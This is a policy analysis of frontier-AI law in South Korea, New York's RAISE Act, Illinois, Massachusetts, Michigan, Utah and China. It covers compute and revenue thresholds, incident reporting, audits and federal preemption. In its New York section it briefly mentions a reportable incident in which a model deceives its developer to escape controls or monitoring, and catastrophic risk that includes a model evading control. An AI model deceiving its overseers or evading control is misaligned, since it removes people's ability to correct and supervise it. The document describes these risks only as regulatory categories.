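BSA's most convincing complaint about the incident rules concerns definitions. Under the draft, an incident occurs when a malfunction or similar failure makes a risk materialise or causes serious harm to public safety. The word "serious" applies only to the part about public safety. Basic rights under Korea's constitution include equality, privacy, free expression, property and the choice of occupation, so a chatbot that makes a false statement about somebody could arguably trigger a report within 24 hours. BSA adds that companies might list fewer risks in their assessments, since an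 unlisted risk is harder to report as having materialised. BSA would limit incidents to specified harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage.

BSA also asks whether the 24 hours begin when the company first suspects an incident, has good reason to believe one has occurred, or has confirmed it. It wants the period to start at confirmation, and it wants the ministry to say whether the developer or the company running the service must report. A developer may not hear of an accident at a customer's site until the customer tells it.

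BSA calls the deadlines too short and compares them with rules abroad. California normally allows 15 days, and requires a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU provision that BSA cites allows between two and 15 days. But it covers high-risk systems, which the EU defines mainly by their use, so it is not the closest match for a rule on frontier AI. BSA would replace the 15-day limit for the final report with "as soon as practicable". That goes too far, because the ministry could hardly enforce it. Requiring an interim report at 15 days and the full analysis later would address most of BSA's concern.

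### Whether to finish the notice now

BSA first asks the ministry not to finalise the notice yet. In the English summary of its *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), BSA argues that binding rules issued now would pre-empt an ongoing review of the act, and that companies might build reporting systems for duties the government then changes. It also repeats its earlier request that Article 32 apply to models rather than systems.

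Unlike BSA, the Federation of Korean Industries wants the ministry to finalise the safety notice quickly, because companies can't tell what to prepare. The request was one of 19 proposals the federation sent to the ministry, which 박 reported in October. The two groups have different members. BSA's include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Some of these are much closer to reaching 10^26 FLOP than any Korean company is likely to be, and they would have to follow the notice first.

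The federation has the better case while the duty remains in force. Delay does not suspend Article 32, and the grace period could end as early as January 2027. If the ministry waited for the review and then for amendments, companies could face enforcement before they had a final notice. BSA's concern would be more persuasive if the government also suspended the duty, as BSA asked in 2025. The ministry does not appear to have publicly answered the August objections.

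### The review of the compute threshold

In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group on improving the act, beginning the review that BSA wants to wait for. The group's members come from universities, industry associations and civil society, and BSA takes part. The ministry explained that its earlier consultations had drawn a wide range of opinions, some of which would need further discussion or changes to the act and decree.

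BSA, a participant in the group, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and who should have to meet it. This list does not come from a published agenda, and the group was still working in late August. Changing the threshold would require only a new decree, but dropping compute as the criterion would require parliament to amend Article 32, which refers to cumulative computation.

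Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Most concern other matters, such as labels on AI-generated content. One, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. It addresses behaviour that a count of training operations can't measure. 안 reported that by 7 August seven of the nine bills had gone to the parliamentary committee for science and technology and two were still open for public comment.

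Kim Sung-won's bill of 3 August comes closest to replacing the compute threshold. It would let the state designate and manage dangerous models, but it appears to leave the threshold in place. Its sponsors stress cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. To designate models, the government would need some way to find out which ones are dangerous.

Korea can currently evaluate AI models only after release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reported in August that the country's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before launch, and that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model in advance. The ministry did not say whether it would create one. The institute's work is close to the post-release testing that ITIF recommended in place of the threshold, but such testing may come too late for a model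 that can break into computer networks.

Recent government policy gives the bill mixed prospects. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for AI legislation (김 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under these principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' present duties rather than add to them. Kim Sung-won's bill does amend the act, but it would probably add duties for companies whose models the state designated. The committee allows faster legislation where misuse of AI creates a real danger to life or basic rights that current law can't handle, and it wants separate laws for defence and national security. The sponsors could rely on the exception for real dangers, while the one for defence and national security might move part of their proposal into a different statute.

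The ministry is also preparing a national AI safety plan. On 30 September, 김 (2026) reported in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* that about 25 people from companies, public bodies and research would start work on the plan in October, and that it was due to be finished in December 2026.

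## New York: from training cost to company revenue

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same threshold as South Korea, 10^26 operations. The Act applies to any developer that trains a foundation model above the threshold and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 used training cost rather than company revenue as a criterion, and it also covered some smaller models built from large ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. She often does this through a "chapter amendment", a second bill that changes the first (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She signed the second bill on 27 March 2026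 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The first text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), numbered S6953-B, with Assembly companion A6453-B. The second is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), numbered S8828, with Assembly companion A9449. The second bill's definitions match those now in the state code, given in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). The bills are clearer than law-firm summaries, which often mix up the two texts. One summary in the National Law Review combines the first text's rule on distilled models with the second text's revenue test, although neither text contains both. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives a start date of July 2027, which is in neither text.

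| | Text signed in December 2025 | Amended text, effective 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI model above 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million | Any foundation model above 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Covered if the compute cost exceeds $5 million | Covered only if their own training passes 10^26 |
| Who has duties | "Large developers", with over $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models | All frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
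| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers only |
| Universities | Exempt when doing academic research | Exempt when doing academic research on AI, if they are in New York |

### What the cost test measured

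The first text defined compute cost as the price of the computing used in a model's final training run. Developers had to use the average published price of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, rather than a price from their own accounts. A company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount would therefore have used the same price as one that paid full rates, and chip owners couldn't have lowered the figure by spreading the cost of their chips over more years.

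The cost of training depends on the number of chip-hours and the price per hour. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that comes to $139 million, and the model is covered. At $1.44 an hour, it comes to $100 million, and at any lower price a model can exceed 10^26 operations without being covered.

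The cost test would have raised the real threshold as computing got cheaper. At 72 cents an hour, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and a developer could have trained up to that amount without being covered. A commenter on *rtfb the raise act*, the blogger Zvi's line-by-line reading of the bill from June 2025, called this a possible loophole that cheaper hardware would make easier to exploit. Because algorithms keep improving, a rising threshold exempts more and more capable models, though someone who wanted the law to cover only the biggest spenders might see it as a useful automatic update.

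The test also favored developers that used their chips efficiently. At $2 per chip-hour, a team running its chips at 60% of peak speed would reach 10^26 operations for about $93 million and would not be covered by the law, while a team running them at 30% would pay $185 million for the same amount of training and would be covered.

Zvi considered the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". It was generous, because the developer made the calculation itself and only had to be reasonable about it, but parts of it were unclear. The bill didn't specify which cloud companies' prices to average, or whether to use hourly rates or the lower rates for long contracts. A developer that trained on chips of its own design, which nobody rented out, might have had no published price to use. "Final training run" excluded failed runs and experiments, but it was unclear whether reinforcement learning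 after the main run counted.

The amendment removes the dollar calculation and settles that last question by adopting California's count, which includes reinforcement learning and other later training by the developer. Like California's law, it also covers only foundation models, which excludes specialised systems such as one trained only to predict protein structures. Such a system could have qualified under the first text, which applied to any AI model.

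### Why the first text covered distilled models

In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of an advanced "teacher" model to improve a weaker "student". Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that developers first used the technique to make small models with abilities comparable to those of large ones. This is a problem for compute thresholds because the student can gain much of the teacher's ability with little training of its own. In comments on a Californian policy report, LawAI gave distillation as one reason why models below a threshold may deserve regulation.

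Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, also defended the clause on the grounds that China uses distillation to get around American controls on chip exports. Spoken Goods' *meet the politician the ai industry is trying to stop* summarises the interview in which he made this argument.

The $5 million test would have reached far below 10^26. At $2 an hour and 40% of peak speed, that sum buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold. But the clause had several limits:

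- The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have similar or equivalent capabilities. A student that copied only the teacher's skill at chemistry might not have qualified.
- The teacher had to pass both the 10^26 and the $100 million tests itself. A model distilled from another distilled model was therefore outside the clause.
- Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a company distilling somebody else's model might not have known whether the teacher qualified.

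A bigger limit was that only large developers had duties, and a company became one only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $6 million would have had no duties. Zvi reported a forecast by OpenAI's o3-pro model that about six distillers, starting with the Canadian company Cohere, would pass the $5 million mark by 2029, but that alone would not have made them large developers.

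The clause would therefore have mattered mostly to laboratories that the law already covered. They would have had to write safety protocols for their more expensive distilled models as well as the originals. The law would not have covered a Chinese company that distilled an American model cheaply, unless the company had also spent heavily on other frontier models.

Lawmakers had already softened the clause for large laboratories during drafting, by moving the $5 million floor into the definition of a frontier model. In the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, the floor was part of the definition of a large developer. An early Assembly print, also published by the New York State Senate, had no floor in its definition of a frontier model, so even a model that cost a few hundred dollars to distil counted. Without the change, large laboratories would have had to write a protocol for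 every small experiment.

The amendment drops distillation. A student model is covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The teacher's training does not appear to count towards the total, because the law counts a model's original training run and later changes to that model, while distillation normally produces a new model. So a company with $600 million in revenue that distils a model for $6 million has no duties because of that model, contrary to the summary in the National Law Review.

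### Who enters and who leaves

Under the first text, a developer that trained one model above both the compute and cost thresholds immediately became a large developer, because that training run alone brought its total spending above $100 million. Under the amended text, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

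The change most clearly benefits start-ups with rich investors and few customers. A new laboratory that raises $3 billion and spends $300 million on one training run would have had every duty in the first text. With no revenue, it now has only the lighter ones. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported this as one of the sponsors' main losses, along with the coverage of Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenue. The point about China is only partly right, because a Chinese laboratory that belongs to a large internet group must count the group's revenue, and one that trains below 10^26 operations would mostly have been exempt under the first text too.

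The amendment also brings in some companies that the first text did not cover. Suppose a retailer with $20 billion in sales trains a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $90 million. The first text would not have covered it, but under the amended law it is a large frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties. The group is probably smaller overall, even though it would now include a company like this retailer.

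The first text made a company responsible if it bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model. The amended text has no such rule. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a model or began to, so a company that only buys a model seems not to be covered unless it also buys the developer.

The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A laboratory whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028, whatever models it releases before then.

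Revenue is easier to check than a developer's own cost estimate, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The essay *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* calls the gap for rich laboratories without revenue the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded such a company. The essay was describing a federal draft that put no duties on these laboratories, so New York's version of the gap is smaller. A later federal bill closed the federal gap by removing the revenue floor for its basic duties. It also added a test of spending on AI development, regardless of how a company books it, so that its heavier duties would cover laboratories with modest revenue and enormous spending. New York could have used a similar test alongside revenue to keep big-spending start-ups under the heavier duties without bringing back cloud price lists.

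### Duties on every frontier developer

From January, any frontier developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially changed one, must publish a transparency report. A developer below the revenue line can leave out safety tests and give only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

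Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

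The first text also set a 72-hour deadline but required reports of more events. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, was reportable if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, theft is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign spy agency could copy a frontier model and secretly use it for months without triggering a report. The amended text does add one kind of reportable event, a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

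### Duties on large frontier developers

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing in detail how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

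The developer's transparency reports must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. The first text instead counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for training and evaluation, so a company needed a safety protocol before using a model internally.

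Large frontier developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's running costs. They must renew the registration every two years, and privately held developers must name any owner with a stake of 5% or more.

### Penalties and exemptions

The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of those in the first text. It also limits the main civil penalties to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) also reads the act as reserving civil enforcement for large frontier developers. A start-up without revenue that hid an incident would therefore break the law but face no fine under this provision. The amendment also removed the attorney general's express power to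 seek a court order against a developer.

A developer that fails to register owes $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. The daily fine adds up to $365,000 over a full year, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. The rule behind the fine may be the more serious threat, because it forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration.

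The amendments narrowed the university exemption. The first text exempted accredited colleges and universities anywhere, as long as they were doing academic research. The amended text exempts only those in New York State, plus Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A large Californian university could in principle count as a large frontier developer, since its revenue may well exceed $500 million, but few universities can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

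### Why the test changed

Hochul's stated reasons concern the bill as a whole. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In her public announcement, quoted in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, she said that building on California's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". She did not explain in either statement why revenue is a better measure than spending. New York seems to have adopted the revenue test along with the rest of California's wording.

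Route Fifty's account of the negotiations supports this. Hochul opened with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53 and treated it as her best offer. The sponsors couldn't accept it, and the talks stalled for a time. Legislative leaders then won back the 72-hour deadline, the requirement for detail in safety plans and an office with broader authority than California's, but not the cost test or the ban on releasing unsafe models.

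The sponsors still presented the result as a victory. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Their joint statement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations among the improvements on California's law. That was a large cut from their own bill, and Bores had thought even the original $10 million might be too low. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the law went no further in substance than California's and that the financial stakes were "modest".

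Industry had strongly opposed the first version of the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called it an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI start-ups. Zvi replied that none of the 9,000 would have had to do anything, and he was largely right, given the bill's $100 million spending test. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, made the better argument that the bill would in effect ban the release of large open-source models and so cut start-ups off from them. The bill didn't explicitly ban these releases, but it forbade releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required developers to test whether others could modify the model dangerously. A company that publishes its weights can't control later modifications, so it would have found that risk harder to rule out. The amendment removed the prohibition on releasing models that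 created such a risk.

Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced the patchwork of state rules. This benefits companies that do business in both states, which can now use one count of computing operations and one revenue figure to determine their status under both laws.

### Registration before the start date

The first, stricter version was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from 19 December, that was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment that postponed it eight days later, so the stricter version seems to have been formally in force until then.

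The new office, called DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state has not named the companies it expects to register, but the office will publish a list of those that do. Incident reports will stay exempt from the state's public records law. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

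DIGIT can write rules to implement the law and may add reporting requirements, but the act gives it no express power to change the 10^26 threshold or the revenue test. Changing either would require a new act. From January 2028 the office must report every year and may recommend amendments. Hochul may act sooner. In September she raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

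## Other US states: what their bills measure

Illinois is the third US state, after California and New York, to put a full set of safety duties on frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. It also uses the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a stricter bill, but the House has not agreed to it. Michigan's bill has stalled, and Utah's failed.

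| Bill | Latest status | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; more duties if revenue exceeded $500 million last year | Safety framework and yearly outside audit |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in the Senate's Assignments Committee since 22 May 2026 | Above 10^26 operations, or compute cost above $100 million | None; developers that publish a safety protocol and transparency report gain protection from lawsuits |
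| Massachusetts S.37 | Replaced by S.2630 in October 2025 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million; or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, no release at unreasonable risk |
| Massachusetts S.2630 | Reported by committee 16 October 2025 | Above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California |
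| Massachusetts Senate economic development bill | Passed the Senate 24 July 2026; in talks with the House | Duties fall on "large frontier developers" | Risk reports, outside testing and yearly audit |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Sent to another committee stage 18 September 2025; no later action by June 2026 | Compute cost of at least $5 million for one model and $100 million in total over 12 months | Safety protocol, reports every 90 days, yearly audit |
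| Utah HB 286 | Failed; filed with unpassed bills 6 March 2026 | At least 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Public safety plan, and a child protection plan for large chatbots |

The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* lists similar frontier bills in Nebraska (LB 1083), Tennessee (HB 1898), Vermont (HB 341) and Virginia (HB 713 and SB 365). Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI bill in 2026 that covers frontier models, chatbots and employment, according to LexBlog. That bill may not use the usual 10^26 threshold, so developers would need to check its definitions.

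### Illinois checks compliance, Massachusetts would test models

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts computation as California does, and its rules on transparency reports and safety incidents are largely the same as New York's. From 2027, a large frontier developer must also file an annual disclosure statement with the state before it can develop or operate a frontier model there. The maximum fines are the same as New York's and likewise apply only to large frontier developers.

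Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in the country to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, must see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has complied with the Act and its own safety framework. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

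The Massachusetts Senate's bill goes further on this point. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to the bill, a large frontier developer would publish a report on catastrophic risk every 180 days and have outsiders evaluate its models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and would say publicly whether they disagreed with its risk report. They would also assess whether the models could automate AI research. The developer would also undergo a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

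The bill's chances are uncertain. The AI provisions are part of a large economic development bill, and the House passed its own version without them by 148 votes to 2 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July. They had not reached agreement by 3 December, and the bill lapses if they don't finish by 5 January 2027.

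The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, proposed in the House, would have defined a large developer as a company that met a threshold of 10^26 operations and either had $500 million in revenue from AI or spent $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would have covered well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which New York's and Illinois's revenue tests miss. Counting only AI revenue would have excluded retailers and banks that earn their money elsewhere. This seems a better test than total revenue, although companies could argue about which revenue comes from AI.

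### Which text each bill copied

The triggers in SB 315, S.2630 and HB 286 repeat California's definitions almost word for word. Michigan's bill sets its thresholds in dollars and dates from June 2025, three months before California's became law. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* groups the bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as followers of California, which is right for the triggers in the first three bills but wrong for Michigan.

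Fewer bills closely resemble the early version of New York's RAISE bill, with its $100 million cost test, than its dollar amounts suggest. The closest is Illinois's SB 3444, which defines a frontier model with the same phrases about computational operations and compute cost. However, a model has to meet only one of the two tests in SB 3444, whereas New York's text required both. Crossing the threshold would have brought duties in New York, but under SB 3444 a developer that crossed it and published its safety documents would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A wide definition therefore favours developers. Minnesota's HF 4532 takes terms such as "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol" from RAISE but would let injured people sue, according to track.mn's summary.

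Michigan's bill has the same $5 million and $100 million figures as RAISE but uses them for different purposes, and it does not mention distillation. Massachusetts S.37 cannot have been based on RAISE, because Senator Barry Finegold filed it in January 2025, before New York's legislature passed RAISE. Its wording closely follows SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In October 2025 a committee replaced S.37 with the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), which has no cost test. New York made the same change two months later.

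Every trigger in the table measures compute in some form, though Michigan's does so only in dollars. Bills on chatbots or hiring usually need no such test because they regulate what a product does. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have combined the two approaches by requiring a child protection plan for chatbots with at least a million monthly users, but only from large frontier developers. A popular companion app that ran on a small model, or on a model rented from another company, would have needed no plan, even though a chatbot's danger to a child has little to do with how much compute was used to train it.

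### How cheaper computing shrinks a cost trigger

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) is the clearest example of how falling prices affect a cost threshold, because it has no operations threshold. It applies only to developers that have built a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing, and one or more models with at least $100 million in total within the previous 12 months. The bill values computing at the market price of cloud services when the developer used it, so as prices fall, developers can use more computing before the bill applies.

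Suppose a company trains one model a year with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, that takes about 83 million chip-hours. With invented prices, the bill would treat the company as follows:

| Year | Price per chip-hour | Operations | Compute cost | Covered in Michigan? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 1.2 × 10^26 | $167 million | Yes | Yes |
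| 2 | $1.50 | 1.2 × 10^26 | $125 million | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $1.10 | 1.2 × 10^26 | $92 million | No | Yes |

The company leaves Michigan's rule once the price drops below $1.20, though it trains exactly as much as before.

The calculated cost also depends on when compute is priced. S.37 used the price at the start of training, while Michigan's bill uses market prices throughout the run. Take a run of 72 million chip-hours, slightly over 10^26 operations, that begins when an hour costs $1.60 and ends when it costs $1.10. The run would cost $115 million under S.37 and, if the price falls steadily, about $97 million under Michigan's bill, which is below the threshold.

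S.37 would have made the problem worse by raising its dollar amounts every year with consumer prices in Boston. With inflation at 3%, the $100 million test would rise to $103 million after a year, even if computing had become a quarter cheaper. An index of computing prices would have kept the test at roughly the same amount of computing. The bill's $10 million test for fine-tuning would have made little difference for years. On the same chips, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, and the price would have to fall below 48 cents an hour before the dollar test excluded anyone.

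An advantage of Michigan's approach is that it adds up spending across a developer's models. Unlike Illinois's bill, it would cover a company that trained ten models for $12 million each, even if none came near 10^26 operations. But the 12-month limit weakens this advantage, because a company that stopped training for a year could fall outside the rule while still selling its models.

### Federal pressure on the states

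President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so Illinois could still pass SB 315 seven months later.

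State AI laws could be challenged under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets federal courts strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate trade. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which could help it survive such a challenge. SB 315's filing requirement has a similar limit, but its other duties apparently do not, which may make them more vulnerable to a challenge.

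Political pressure has had a quicker effect than litigation, at least in Utah. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that called the bill "unfixable" and cited only the administration's AI agenda as a reason. The House majority leader, a Republican like the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then had the House set the bill aside. It never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia blamed the memo.

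Congress could override the states directly but has not agreed on how. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* recounts two failures: Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and a later attempt to attach a ban to defence legislation also failed. Two drafts from 2026 offered federal duties in exchange:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law instead, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
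- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. It too would override state AI laws.

The June draft would have suspended most of SB 315, because that law regulates model developers. It might have spared rules about finished products, such as Utah's on chatbots. In mid-September, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress. Neither draft had become law by then, so a developer preparing for January should plan to comply with the Illinois law.

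### One national rule or several state ones

The administration mainly objects that companies face different laws in different states. A developer releases the same model in all fifty states, so differing rules add paperwork and legal risk without making the model safer. OpenAI made a similar argument in letters to Massachusetts legislators in August, warning of "fragmented oversight" and asking them to adopt yearly audits like those in Illinois. Google also opposes the Massachusetts provisions, while Anthropic supports them.

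State politicians from both parties respond that Congress has left them to regulate AI. Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling (quoted in Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also defended the states' role after the memo (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). Republican legislators from several states objected to the pressure in a joint letter (quoted in a 2026 article by the law firm Mintz).

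The states also argue that they have already created something close to a national rule. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) agrees that the three states' laws set a national standard in practice. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill for much the same reason and called the approach a kind of "reverse federalism", according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

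The states are largely right about who is covered, because the three laws share their main definitions. The complaint about a patchwork is more convincing when applied to duties. California normally allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York requires a new registration every two years and Illinois every year, and each charges large developers a share of its costs. If the Massachusetts bill passes, the same companies will also need outside evaluations at least three times a year.

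A federal law could remove this duplication, but it could also weaken the safeguards, depending on what it replaces them with. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Illinois's law takes a more cautious approach. It lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if the state has found that rule at least equivalent on incident reports and independent audits.

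## China: which AI services must be assessed and filed

China has no training-compute threshold. Providers of generative AI must assess the security of a service and file it with the authorities if it is open to the public and could shape public opinion or mobilise people, however little computation went into the model. Providers had filed 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办, CAC). By comparison, the South Korean government knew of no system covered by its compute rule when the rule took effect.

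Three sets of rules, all in force, set out the procedure. The CAC issued rules on security assessments for online services in 2018, and four agencies added provisions on recommendation algorithms in 2022. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in July 2023, requires providers of generative AI to carry out the assessment and filing that the earlier rules established.

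### Who has to file

The Interim Measures apply to services that offer generated content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes research and development, as well as business and industrial uses that don't serve the public directly.

An AI service offered to the public must be assessed and filed if it has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". The 2018 rules, translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) by Stanford University's DigiChina project, apply this phrase to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, streaming and mini-apps. They also apply it to any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities". The definition sets no minimum for users, revenue or model size.

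The CAC wrote that list for platforms on which people talk to one another. It covers chatbots less clearly, because a chatbot answers one person at a time, but the number of filings suggests that the authorities read the list broadly. A company with a general-purpose public chatbot therefore probably has to file. A tool that only turns floor plans into pictures of rooms has a better case for not filing, though the rest of the Interim Measures would still apply to it.

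Some technology suppliers have filing duties too. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, describes a further set of rules on "deep synthesis", which covers generated voices, images and virtual people. Since January 2023, those rules have required an algorithm filing from both the company that runs such a service and the one that supplies its technology, if the service can influence opinion or mobilise people.

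### The security assessment

A provider may assess its own service or hire an outside firm. Under the 2018 rules, the assessment concentrates on control over users and content, and it covers the risk of "losing control over social mobilization". It also covers whether the provider has enough security staff, verifies users' real identities, logs their activity, and can stop illegal content from spreading. The provider's handling of complaints is assessed too, as are its arrangements for helping the internet regulator, the police and the state security services.

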